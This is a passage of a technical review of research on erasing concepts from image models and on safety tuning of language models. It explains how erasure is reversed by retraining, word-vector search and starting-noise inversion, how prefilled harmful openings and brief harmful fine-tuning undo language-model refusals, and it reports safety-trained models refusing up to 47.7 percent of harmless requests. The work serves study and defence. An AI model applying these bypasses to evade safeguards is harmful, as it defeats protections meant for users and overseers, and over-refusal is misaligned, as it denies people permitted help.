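| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

MACE combines closed-form edits with some retraining. Erased objects sometimes appeared in images without being requested. For example, a model drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane.

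Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified diffusion model whose noise prediction is a linear function of the image, $Wx_t$. Erasure sets $W$ to zero along the directions that represent the concept. They proved that further training at least partly rebuilds $W$ along those directions whenever the training signal from the new pictures overlaps with them, even slightly. Erasure here leaves nothing about the concept in $W$, so the model relearns it from similar pictures. The return of an object, such as a ship, might have a similar explanation. Faces are harder to explain this way, because pictures of other people don't show what an erased person looks like. The celebrity result is therefore strong evidence that ESD had left the faces in the weights.

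UCE's resistance doesn't mean that it removed the concepts. UCE redirects a name to a more general idea, and training on other names does little to undo that. Searching for word vectors bypasses the name, and in Lu and colleagues' tests, this defeated UCE more often than it defeated the other methods tested.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten objects with ESD and UCE, then revived them with training aimed directly at the erased concept, using either a reversed form of the ESD objective or example pictures. The objects were recognisable in 74.9 percent of the original model's images.

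| Erasure method | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

For one of the objects, a cassette player, either kind of training took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppressed the concepts but did not eliminate them. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than the celebrity result, because example pictures can teach a model something it never knew. One of their results for artistic styles suggests that this happened. On a measure of similarity to Caravaggio's style, the original model scored 0.23, and an ESD model trained on examples scored 0.97. Training that only recovered what the edit had hidden should not exceed the original score by so much.

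These experiments do show that anyone with the weights and some pictures of the concept can easily reverse erasure. How quickly a concept returns by accident depends partly on which weights the edit changed. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) continued training edited models on other concepts, starting with those closest in meaning to the erased one. Golf balls returned to an ESD-u model after only 50 pictures and to an ESD-x model somewhat later. Van Gogh's style eventually returned to the ESD-u model but not to the ESD-x or UCE models. Aladawi and colleagues attribute ESD-u's weakness to its choice of weights, which ordinary further training also updates and can easily change back.

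They also tested a defence that adds a short round of training while avoiding changes along directions the model uses for visually similar concepts. It delayed the return of golf balls to the ESD-u model but didn't prevent it. For Van Gogh, it lowered the highest recognition rate during later training from 71.4 to 28.6 percent, just under the 30 percent they counted as a revival.

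## Generating without a text prompt from edited image models

Someone who downloads an edited image model can leave the prompt empty. If the edit changed only the model's responses to prompts, this might be enough to get around it. The bypass argument has four premises:

1. The edit leaves the null prediction nearly unchanged.
2. The target concept has an appreciable probability in the unconditional distribution.
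3. The user can choose the null prompt.
4. The user can find, or steer towards, the rare outputs that contain the concept.

The argument doesn't always need all four. If the concept is common under the null prompt, a user can draw images at random until it appears. If it is rare, random draws are impractical, and the bypass works only if the user can steer the sampling or choose its starting point.

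### Whether edits leave the null prediction alone

Studies of concept erasure rarely report how far an edit moves the null prediction (the model's output for an empty prompt), so most of the evidence is indirect. The training objective is conclusive only for methods such as Hong, Lee and Woo's, which penalises any drift, whereas ESD and UCE allow some.

Guidance magnifies any general shift in the null prediction, so such a shift would damage pictures unrelated to the erased concept. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 30,000 images of everyday scenes from each of eight models edited to erase Van Gogh. FID was 14.0 for the original model and between 12.4 and 15.8 for the edited ones. Unless the prompted predictions shifted in the same way, the null prediction can't have changed much for such scenes. But the null prediction also depends on the noisy image, so an edit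 could change it for partly denoised Van Goghs and not for partly denoised street scenes. Pictures of everyday scenes would hardly show such a change.

A training experiment in the same paper addresses this gap. The researchers used paired images to train Stable Diffusion to turn Van Gogh-style pictures into realistic versions of the same scenes. When they trained only the prompted prediction, a test that uses no text still recovered the style in 66 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the unedited model. When they trained only the null prediction, the rate fell to 2 percent. Training a model's response to prompts can therefore leave its unprompted behaviour largely intact, even though both depend on the same weights.

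### How often the concept appears by chance

No published study seems to have directly counted how often an erased concept appears in random null-prompt samples. Researchers nearly always evaluate edited models with prompts, because they want to know whether a prompt can still produce the concept.

Some edits incidentally give a rough estimate of how often a model generates a concept without a text prompt. If an edit maps a concept perfectly to the empty prompt, prompting with the concept's name produces random samples from the prior. In Bui and colleagues' experiment, this kind of edit completely removed the English springer, so springers must be rare in such samples.

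The ESD edits that Lu and colleagues tested also made images prompted with the concept more like unprompted ones, and few of those images still showed the erased object. These low rates are an even rougher guide to how often the prior produces the concept, because an incomplete edit would make the estimate too high and ESD's push away from the concept would make it too low.

Broad kinds of content are probably more common. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports that a prompt for an oil painting of a model, with no mention of nudity, produced a nude about 13 percent of the time. *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion adds watermarks and unsafe content that nobody requested. These images came from prompts, but content that appears under many different prompts should also make up a noticeable share of the prior. The bypass argument's second premise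 is therefore plausible for nudity and watermarks, but not for a little-known person's face.

Finding a rare concept by random sampling takes a large number of images, which a person or a detector has to check.

Steering is much less sensitive to a concept's rarity than random sampling is. For the common and rare concepts in the earlier example, with unconditional shares of 0.5 and 0.0005 percent, Zhu's formula gives minimum total corrections of 5.3 and 12.2. The rare concept needs a thousand times as many random draws but only 2.3 times as much steering. However, steering requires a guide that already contains information about the concept, such as a classifier or a set of example pictures. Zhu's measurements used prompts that name the concept, so they don't show how well steering works under the null prompt.

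### Choosing where sampling starts

With the null prompt and a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, each starting noise sample produces exactly one image. Drawing these samples at random measures how often the model generates the erased concept, whereas searching for a sample that produces it can show only that at least one exists.

Rusanovsky and colleagues found suitable starting points for models edited with nine methods, but they supplied a caption during the search and the generation. TINA+, which Xiang and colleagues published in August 2026, uses no text. It starts with a picture of the erased concept generated by the original model, then searches for starting noise from which the edited model reproduces that picture under the null prompt. A classifier then checks whether the result shows the concept.

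The researchers tested twelve editing methods, though not every method on every concept. Three of the eight methods tested on Van Gogh are new to this report. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) reduces the image's attention to the concept's words, AC (Ablating Concepts) retrains the model to treat the concept as a more neutral one, and SPM adds a small adapter to the network. The table below shows how often a style classifier recognised Van Gogh. The third column gives the highest rate from six tests that search for prompts or word vectors.

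| Method | Plain prompts | Best text-based test | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76% | 96% | 76% |
| SPM | 42% | 88% | 74% |
| AC | 12% | 77% | 72% |
| RECE | 18% | 64% | 72% |
| MACE | 4% | 56% | 72% |
| FMN | 10% | 56% | 70% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |

Across the edited models, the best text-based rate ranges from 4 to 88 percent, while the TINA+ rate ranges only from 46 to 74 percent. TINA+ did worse than the best text-based test on SPM and AC, so it isn't simply a stronger test. It is most informative for STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which are trained specifically to resist text-based recovery.

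The contrast is even greater for faces. After STEREO erased three celebrities, five text-based tests recovered none of them. TINA+ recovered one celebrity in 94 percent of cases and the other two in 46 and 64 percent. For four objects erased with STEREO, TINA+ succeeded in 66 to 80 percent of cases, while no text-based test succeeded in more than 10 percent.

The result also extends beyond Stable Diffusion's architecture. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, an image model built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. After the edit, none of 50 images generated with ordinary prompting showed a parachute, but TINA+ recovered one in 42 of 50 cases.

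An edit can therefore withstand extensive searches for prompts and still fail a test without text. However, TINA+ is of little practical use for obtaining forbidden pictures, because the user must already have the picture that the model is to reproduce. It is mainly useful as evidence about what the edit left in the weights.

### Whether the starting point carries the answer

Because the search begins with the target picture, the starting noise may already encode that picture. Two unprompted runs of the same model with a deterministic sampler differ only in their starting noise, so all the information that distinguishes one picture from another must come from that noise.

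Photo-editing methods use this property. They find starting noise for a user's photograph so that the model can regenerate the photograph with changes. The person in it may not appear in the model's training data, so regenerating a face does not by itself show that the model has learned it.

In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues published TINA, the first version of the test, and called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge had survived. They later tried the method on a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing. The table gives the share of 50 target pictures for which a classifier still recognised the concept in that network's output.

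| Version of the test | Van Gogh | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with one of TINA+'s two safeguards | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

The untrained network reached 60 percent for Van Gogh, higher than the 44 percent that TINA had originally found for the model edited with STEREO. The 44 percent is therefore not evidence that the edited model had kept the style.

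The safeguard that brought the rate to zero is a penalty that TINA+ applies during the search if the overall size of the numbers in the noisy image collapses. Adding noise to a picture changes this size predictably, but in the untrained network it collapsed.

This control is a substantial improvement, but Xiang and colleagues chose the penalty after seeing how the untrained network produced its false reconstructions, so its success on that network is less surprising than success on a new one would be. The published control also covers only one style and one celebrity. Finding zero recoveries in 50 pictures of each is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 6 percent.

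The penalty also checks very little of the starting noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood check has the same limitation, because the negative log-likelihood of a noise vector $z$ with $D$ entries is

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$$

With $D = 16{,}384$ and a vector of typical length, this formula gives about 23,250, the same value as for random noise. The result depends on the vector's length but not its direction, so a starting point can have an ordinary length while the pattern of its numbers encodes a picture. High likelihood doesn't guarantee a good image either. The vector of all zeros is the most likely one, but Rusanovsky and colleagues got a poor picture from it.

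An untrained network is also a weak control because it can't draw anything. A better control would be a fully trained network that had never seen the concept. It would still have learned about night skies, thick paint and human faces, and that knowledge might be enough to reproduce a supplied Van Gogh or portrait. Xiang and colleagues report no such control.

The nearest evidence is Rusanovsky and colleagues' shuffled church photograph, an image unlike anything a model normally learns to draw. The edited model's reconstruction scored only 15 decibels on PSNR, a measure of how closely two images match pixel by pixel, while reconstructions of ordinary pictures of erased concepts averaged at least 25. A difference of ten decibels corresponds to a tenfold difference in squared error. The model's general drawing ability can thus partly reproduce an unfamiliar picture, and it should reproduce an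 unfamiliar face more accurately, because faces resemble one another.

Xiang and colleagues also examined the internal values of ESD models from which they had erased churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench (a freshwater fish). The starting points for the four objects were not visibly different, but the internal values formed a separate cluster for each object. This is consistent with the models retaining information about the objects. However, a church and a parachute would probably produce different internal values in any network that can generate both.

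*VisualErase* shows that TINA+ does not work on every trained network. After the researchers trained both the prompted and the null predictions to avoid Van Gogh's style, TINA+ recovered the style in none of the 50 cases, and ordinary images remained nearly as good as the original model's. But they trained the network to change the same kind of pictures that the test used, so the result shows that an edit can block this route and does not show that the route depends on having learned the concept.

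TINA+ is therefore better evidence about the null prediction than about knowledge. If an edit had greatly changed the null prediction for noisy Van Goghs, the model should have had trouble regenerating them, as it did after the *VisualErase* training. The high recovery rates suggest that most edits didn't greatly change this prediction, but they don't show how often an edited model would produce a Van Gogh from random noise without a prompt.

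### What counts as a recovery

Recovery rates also depend on how a study detects the removed concept. Most nudity studies use NudeNet, a detector that marks body parts in an image, but they configure it differently. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows several published benchmarks that require different NudeNet versions, lists of body parts and confidence thresholds, so a picture of a bare-chested man can count as nudity in one benchmark but not in another.

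Counts of "exposed" body parts can overstate nudity. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports 809 exposed body parts in 4,703 images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 424 of them were armpits, bellies or feet. The researchers also inspected images from their edited model and found six that NudeNet had wrongly flagged for exposed genitals.

In *VisualErase*, Xiang and colleagues introduced a stricter judge, which counts an image only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. It combines NudeNet's confidence with the LlavaGuard model's answers to questions about the image. On 83 labelled images, the judge accepted 15 of the 19 that showed explicit nudity and none of the other 64. The researchers used the same 83 images to set its thresholds, so its error rates may be higher on new images.

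The table compares the two judges on the TINA+ results. It also includes SalUn, a method that retrains the weights that most influence the concept.

| Method | Plain prompts, stricter judge | TINA+, NudeNet | TINA+, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 35.6% | 100.0% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 2.5% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 97.5% | 41.5% |
| RECE | 0.8% | 93.2% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
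| SalUn | 0.0% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |

The two judges' results appear to be directly comparable. Both sets of percentages are consistent with a total of 118 cases, and the NudeNet figures match those in the TINA+ paper. For STEREO, that paper gives 97.46 percent, or 115 of the 118 cases, while the stricter judge accepted 56.

The scoring complicates the comparison with the unedited model, because a case counts as a success if either the ordinary prompted image or the TINA+ image shows nudity. This doesn't affect STEREO's rate under the stricter judge, since its prompted images never showed nudity. But the unedited model reached 35.6 percent from prompted images alone, so its rate from TINA+ images alone could be well below 42.4 percent.

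STEREO's recovery rate falls by half under the stricter judge, but the edit doesn't look more effective because the rate is still slightly above the unedited model's. The difference is six cases and could easily be chance. SalUn's apparent ranking also changes, from most resistant under NudeNet to tied with STEREO for the highest recovery rate under the stricter judge.

The low ceiling suggests that many of the target pictures did not show explicit nudity under the stricter definition, so the 97.46 percent figure overstates how often TINA+ recovered explicit images. But neither judge's results provide much evidence that STEREO prevented recovery relative to the unedited model.

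The choice of judge also affects the results for the researchers' own method, *VisualErase*. Its TINA+ recovery rate is 19.5 percent with NudeNet and zero with the stricter judge. The researchers' examples of NudeNet's mistakes include suits of armour, puppets and covered people, which supports using a stricter judge. Still, an independent group should check the calibration because the result depends so heavily on it.

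Differences between sets of cases can also look like improvements in the attack. For STEREO, the nudity recovery rate was 80.99 percent with the original TINA and 97.46 percent with TINA+. These percentages imply 115 flagged cases in each study, out of 142 in the first and 118 in the second.

Detectors for other concepts have similar problems. A celebrity detector identified the erased singer in eight images that text-based tests had generated with the *VisualErase* model, but Xiang and colleagues saw no recognisable likeness in any of them. The object classifier often labelled other fish, blurred objects and fishing scenes as tench, so Xiang and colleagues gave no recovery rates for tench in *VisualErase*, although the TINA+ paper had reported an average of 75 percent.

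### What hosted access prevents

Both TINA+ and the search by Rusanovsky and colleagues depend on choosing the starting noise and examining the network's noise predictions. A hosted service that takes text and returns a finished picture allows neither.

Some services let users set a seed, a number from which the software generates its random starting noise. Users can repeat a random draw by reusing its seed, but they can't choose the 16,384 noise values themselves. If the service accepts an empty prompt, they can still generate images in which the concept appears at its base rate. The operator can prevent this by refusing empty prompts or replacing them with a standard text.

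The operator also chooses the sampler, which can matter as much as the prompt. Lu and colleagues prompted models edited with ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE for the erased concepts. The models produced them in close to zero percent of images with a deterministic sampler, but in 13 to 20 percent with an ordinary sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. If the researchers kept the best of several images in this test, as they did in their main noise test, selection explains part of the increase.

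Hosted services can add protection with filters. An empty prompt gives an input filter nothing to block, but an output filter still checks the finished picture. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a hosted GPT-based image service to replace a celebrity's face with that of an unknown person. The service blocked the first request at the output stage. When they reworded it, the input filter rejected it because it involved a public figure. These refusals show that filters can act at both stages, but not how reliable they are. They also show a drawback of filtering, since the researchers were trying to remove the celebrity's identity from the picture.

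None of these restrictions applies to released weights. But the published tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original version is also public, so anyone who wants the erased concept can prompt the original model for it by name. The bypass matters more when a developer releases only the edited version. Even then, protecting the null prompt alone would achieve little, because users could still search for word vectors that bring the concept back or retrain the model on pictures of it.

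## What instruction tuning changes in a base language model

A developer can sometimes change an image model's response to a prompt without changing its response to the null prompt. A language model has no such separation, because the same weights process the prompt and the answer as one sequence of tokens. The effect of a safety measure on the unprompted distribution therefore depends on what the developer changes.

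The lightest measure is a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the user's first message, for example to rule out certain topics. It does not change the model's weights, so the model's distribution over whole texts stays the same. Anyone who runs the model without the system prompt gets the original behaviour.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. The common version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Detaching the adapter restores the base model. While attached, it acts on every input, including a lone start symbol, and changes a layer's output for any vector $v$ unless $BAv = 0$. A developer can also add $BA$ to $W$ permanently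 and release only the sum. Users then cannot undo the change without the adapter file.

Full fine-tuning updates weights throughout the network. The model uses the same weights to generate text without a prompt, so its unprompted distribution may change too. Users can recover the original distribution only if the developer has also released the base model.

Developers can also train the effect of a system prompt into the weights. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a safety instruction to one frozen copy of a model and train another copy, which never receives the instruction, to match the first copy's token probabilities. For harmless requests, they instruct the frozen copy to be helpful instead. They chose the safety instruction by testing how often each of 30 candidates turned an unsafe answer from the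 frozen copy into a safe one. In later training runs on three models, they used instructions with success rates from 9 to 78 percent, and higher rates led to safer models. The safer behaviour no longer depends on an instruction that someone could leave out, but the training updates every weight and may also affect unprompted text.

### Guidance without a null prompt

The closest formal parallel to the image case comes from Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, who applied the guidance formula to the log-probabilities of the next token. With $c$ as the prompt and $w_{<i}$ as the answer so far, the new score for a token $w_i$ is

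$$\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}) + s\,\big[\log p(w_i \mid c, w_{<i}) - \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\big]$$

The software then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first has a probability of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. At $s = 1$ its probability stays at 0.6. At $s = 2$ the two tokens have weights of 0.6² ÷ 0.2 = 1.8 and 0.4² ÷ 0.8 = 0.2, so the first token's probability rises to 0.9.

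A language model needs no special training to make the unprompted prediction, because it has learned from passages that start at many different points and can continue the answer without the prompt. But this prediction is a poor substitute for the prior because it still depends on the answer so far, which may make the missing question obvious. In their benchmark tests, Sanchez and colleagues also kept the prompt's last token when making this prediction. As with images, guidance at each step doesn't sample exactly from the corresponding product of whole distributions, because the software rescales the probabilities separately at each token.

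Guidance made the prompt more influential. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model improved from 73.6 to 81.3 percent at $s = 1.5$. Sanchez and colleagues also used the formula to strengthen system prompts, replacing the empty prompt with a chatbot's default system prompt. At $s = 3$, human judges found that the guided answer followed the new system prompt better 75 percent of the time, and the answers remained about as relevant to the user's question. Stronger guidance eventually made results worse, as it does with images. In programming tests, models under guidance never solved some problems that they had occasionally solved without it.

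Sanchez and colleagues hypothesised that instruction tuning, like guidance, makes a base model's output depend more on the prompt. They tested this with Falcon-7b and its instruction-tuned version. Guidance made the base model's next-token distribution about as narrow as the tuned model's, but the two mostly favoured different tokens. They rejected the hypothesis, which means tuning must do something other than exaggerate the difference the prompt makes.

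### What reward training aims for

For reinforcement learning, one can work out the target exactly. Developers usually reward good answers and penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which keeps it from exploiting flaws in the reward. Let $p_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of an answer $y$ to some fixed prompt, $r(y)$ the reward, and $b$ the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

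$$\sum_y p(y)\, r(y) \;-\; b \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $p_0$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/b\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = b \log p^*(y) - b \log p_0(y) + b \log Z$. If one substitutes this for the reward, the terms with $p_0$ cancel and the objective becomes

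$$b \log Z \;-\; b \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

Only the last term, a negative KL divergence, depends on $p$, so the objective is largest when $p = p^*$. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) states the same result with $1/b$ as a single constant and uses it to adjust answers without retraining the model.

Suppose the base model gives an unwanted answer 20 percent of the time, and every such answer earns 5 points less than the alternatives. With $b = 1$, the odds of the unwanted answer fall from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^{-5}$, or 0.0017, which is a probability of about 0.17 percent. With $b = 2$ the probability would be 2.0 percent, and with $b = 0.5$ about one in 88,000. The probability never reaches zero, because $\exp(r/b)$ is positive for any finite reward. An answer that the base model could never give stays impossible, because multiplying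 zero by a finite factor still gives zero.

This formula resembles the one behind ESD, with the reward in place of the implied classifier. As with ESD, training moves the model toward the target distribution only for the prompts it uses. If those prompts are all chats, the formula doesn't determine what the tuned model writes after a start symbol.

The result also assumes that the network can represent $p^*$ and that training reaches it. Developers have often already fine-tuned the reference model on example answers, in which case 20 percent would be the rate after that fine-tuning. Finally, the reward must identify the unwanted answers correctly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies the best performance any training algorithm could achieve with a given reward and base model, and the limits it describes also depend on an ideal reward.

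In practice, the penalty is often too weak to explain the unwanted answers that remain. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, to handle harmful requests. The penalty's weight was 0.001 for their smaller models, and each part of the reward ranged from 0 to 1. If that weight were exactly $b$, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds of an unsafe answer by $e^{-1000}$. The match isn't exact because the training algorithm rescales rewards and averages the penalty over tokens, but the predicted rate would still be practically zero. Yet their 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of the prompts in one set of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around safety training. More likely, training stopped short of the optimum or the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

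### Behaviours that keep some probability

A behaviour that is rare on average may still be common after some prompts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about when such prompts exist. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a given behaviour, such as politeness, and write the model's distribution as a mixture:

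$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

The ill-behaved component $P_-$ has the small weight $\alpha$, and its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt at all. The theorem also requires the two components to be distinguishable. On average, each new sentence drawn from $P_-$ must favour $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ in log-probability. Then for any margin $\epsilon$, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The prompt needs no more than

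$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. This follows from Bayes' rule, because text typical of $P_-$ is evidence that the rest will come from $P_-$ too. If $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million and each sentence adds exactly $\beta = 5$, the weight of $P_-$ is 3 percent after three sentences and 83 percent after four. From experiments with LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is then between two and seven sentences.

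Further theorems cover common safeguards. A system prompt increases the prompt length that guarantees misbehaviour, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length, but doesn't rule misbehaviour out. Generating $n$ answers and showing the user only the best one adds $\log(n)/\beta$ sentences to that length. With $\beta = 5$, choosing from 64 answers adds less than one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues also tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B chat, an instruction-tuned model. They could not extract a real ill-behaved component, so they trained a LoRA version of the model to be disagreeable and used that instead. When given this version's text, the chat model's output came to match it after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. The default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

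According to the paper's abstract, the result applies, within the framework, to any behaviour with finite probability. Outside the framework, a behaviour can have positive probability even if no prompt can make it likely. For example, if a model writes a rude sentence 1 percent of the time, whatever comes before it, no prompt can raise that probability. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no persistently rude component for a prompt to bring out. A network assigns at least a tiny probability to nearly every text, so positive probability alone is weak evidence that a prompt can make a given text likely.

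Another objection is that the theorem assumes $P_-$ stays bad after every prompt, whereas real text can change direction, as when a rude character in a story apologises. The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary users will come across the prompts that trigger bad behaviour. A prompt that makes a very rare behaviour almost certain must itself be very rare in text the model generates, by the same upper bound that applied to erased image concepts. This offers little protection against someone who writes such a prompt deliberately. The theorem doesn't cover filters outside the model or later changes to its weights. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is only one way to model behaviour, and they recommend methods that control a model while it is running.

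### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) suggested that safety tuning mostly changed how chatbots began their answers. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their tuned versions on 330 harmful requests. The tuned models nearly always refused, and over 96 percent of their answers began with one of a few stock phrases. The researchers also measured how far each tuned model's predictions diverged from its base model's at each token of harmful answers written by another model. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

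An untuned model's answer can depend heavily on its opening words. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When its answer had to start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal is seldom followed by what the person asked for. Harmful openings had the opposite effect on the tuned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. It continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0 percent when given the first forty.

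The formula for reward training helps explain this pattern. Suppose an answer has begun badly and every possible continuation earns the same low reward. The factor $\exp(r/b)$ is then the same for every continuation and cancels, so the ideal tuned model continues exactly as the base model would and differs only in how likely it is to start that way. If answers that recover from a bad start earn more reward, the ideal model also makes recovery more likely. A recovery with a base probability of 1 percent and a reward advantage of 5 should become 60 percent likely at $b = 1$. But Qi and colleagues point out that training rarely reaches this optimum. People don't write example answers that start harmfully and then refuse, and once a model reliably opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning almost never samples a bad start to learn from.

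Further training can quickly undo such a shallow change. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 22.4 percent after two update steps and to 87.9 percent after six. The predictions for the first tokens again changed most. Harmless data could also weaken safety. After training on summaries of conversations, the Llama model gave harmful answers at a rate of 23.4 percent, but the Gemma model's rate was only 2.0 percent.

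The main remedy was to train the model on artificial answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Training on 256 such examples, along with ordinary requests to preserve usefulness, made the model also diverge from the base model at much later tokens. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after this training.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
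| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-searched text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On ordinary requests, the win rate against an older model fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. However, the new model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

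To address that problem, Qi and colleagues proposed a training loss that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens of an answer and allows more change in later tokens. Training on the 100 harmful examples raised the rate to only 4.6 percent with this loss, compared with 88.9 percent with the ordinary loss. The models still learned most harmless tasks about as well, although Llama scored 37.4 percent on school mathematics instead of 41.7 percent. A company can impose this loss when it trains customers' models on its own servers, but it can't impose it on someone who has downloaded the weights.

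### Later decisions and sustained changes

At least one method from 2026 doesn't produce the pattern that Qi and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues reward a reasoning model for recognising harmful intent in its chain of thought, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering useful alternatives. They found that the token-by-token divergence between the model before and after this training stayed high across the response on safety data but low on general data.

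For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers to the jailbreak prompts rose from 53.2 to 98.4 percent. The score on a test of whether the reasoning itself handles risks properly rose from 24.6 to 77.9 percent. Average performance in mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8 percent. But the model refused 47.7 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 4.7 percent. Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered this to 22.3 percent.

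Sustained divergence can be weak evidence of deep suppression, because its meaning depends on the text researchers use to measure it. A large divergence late in a harmful answer suggests that the tuned model would try to stop, but late in a careful safety analysis it may show only that the earlier model would have written something else. The earlier model here was a reasoning model that had already gone through post-training, so these measurements can't be compared directly with those from a pretrained base model.

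Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short stretch of text largely determines the answer, and they place that stretch before the reply. Their model writes a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning can simply reward the right decision because the researchers know in advance which training conversations are harmful. They designed the method for attacks that spread a request over several messages.

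The divergence caused by this training extends across the assessment and peaks near the decision, so the important choice comes later in the text. The divergence then fades, and the reply is again close to what the model would have written without the training. When Ma and colleagues changed the decision by hand, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Even before training, forcing a refusal always led to a safe reply. But training without the decision line made the model less safe against human-written attacks than it was originally.

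With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average share of safe replies across five tests rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent. Only 58.5 percent of replies to human-written attacks were safe. On two tests of harmless requests, refusals rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent on one and from 30.0 to 54.4 percent on the other. As in Sun and colleagues' work, the starting models were already instruction-tuned.

Other researchers still aim for an early effect. Fu and colleagues measured how a safety instruction changed a small reasoning model's predictions on 500 harmful requests, and found that the difference peaked within the first ten tokens and had faded after about thirty. Their training reproduces this pattern to leave the model's general reasoning alone. An early change can therefore make sense in a hosted service that doesn't let users write the beginning of the model's answer. Some services have let users do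 this, and Qi and colleagues cite Anthropic's interface for Claude as an example.

### Selecting abilities or adding them

The early-token results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in the 2023 LIMA paper. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their main evidence was that a large base model became a capable assistant after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

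Qi and colleagues' experiment with refusal openings supports the idea in the case of safety, because the base models could already continue a refusal sensibly. Fu and colleagues' finding that an instruction alone can turn most unsafe answers into safe ones also supports it, but their models had already been through post-training and may have learned to refuse there.

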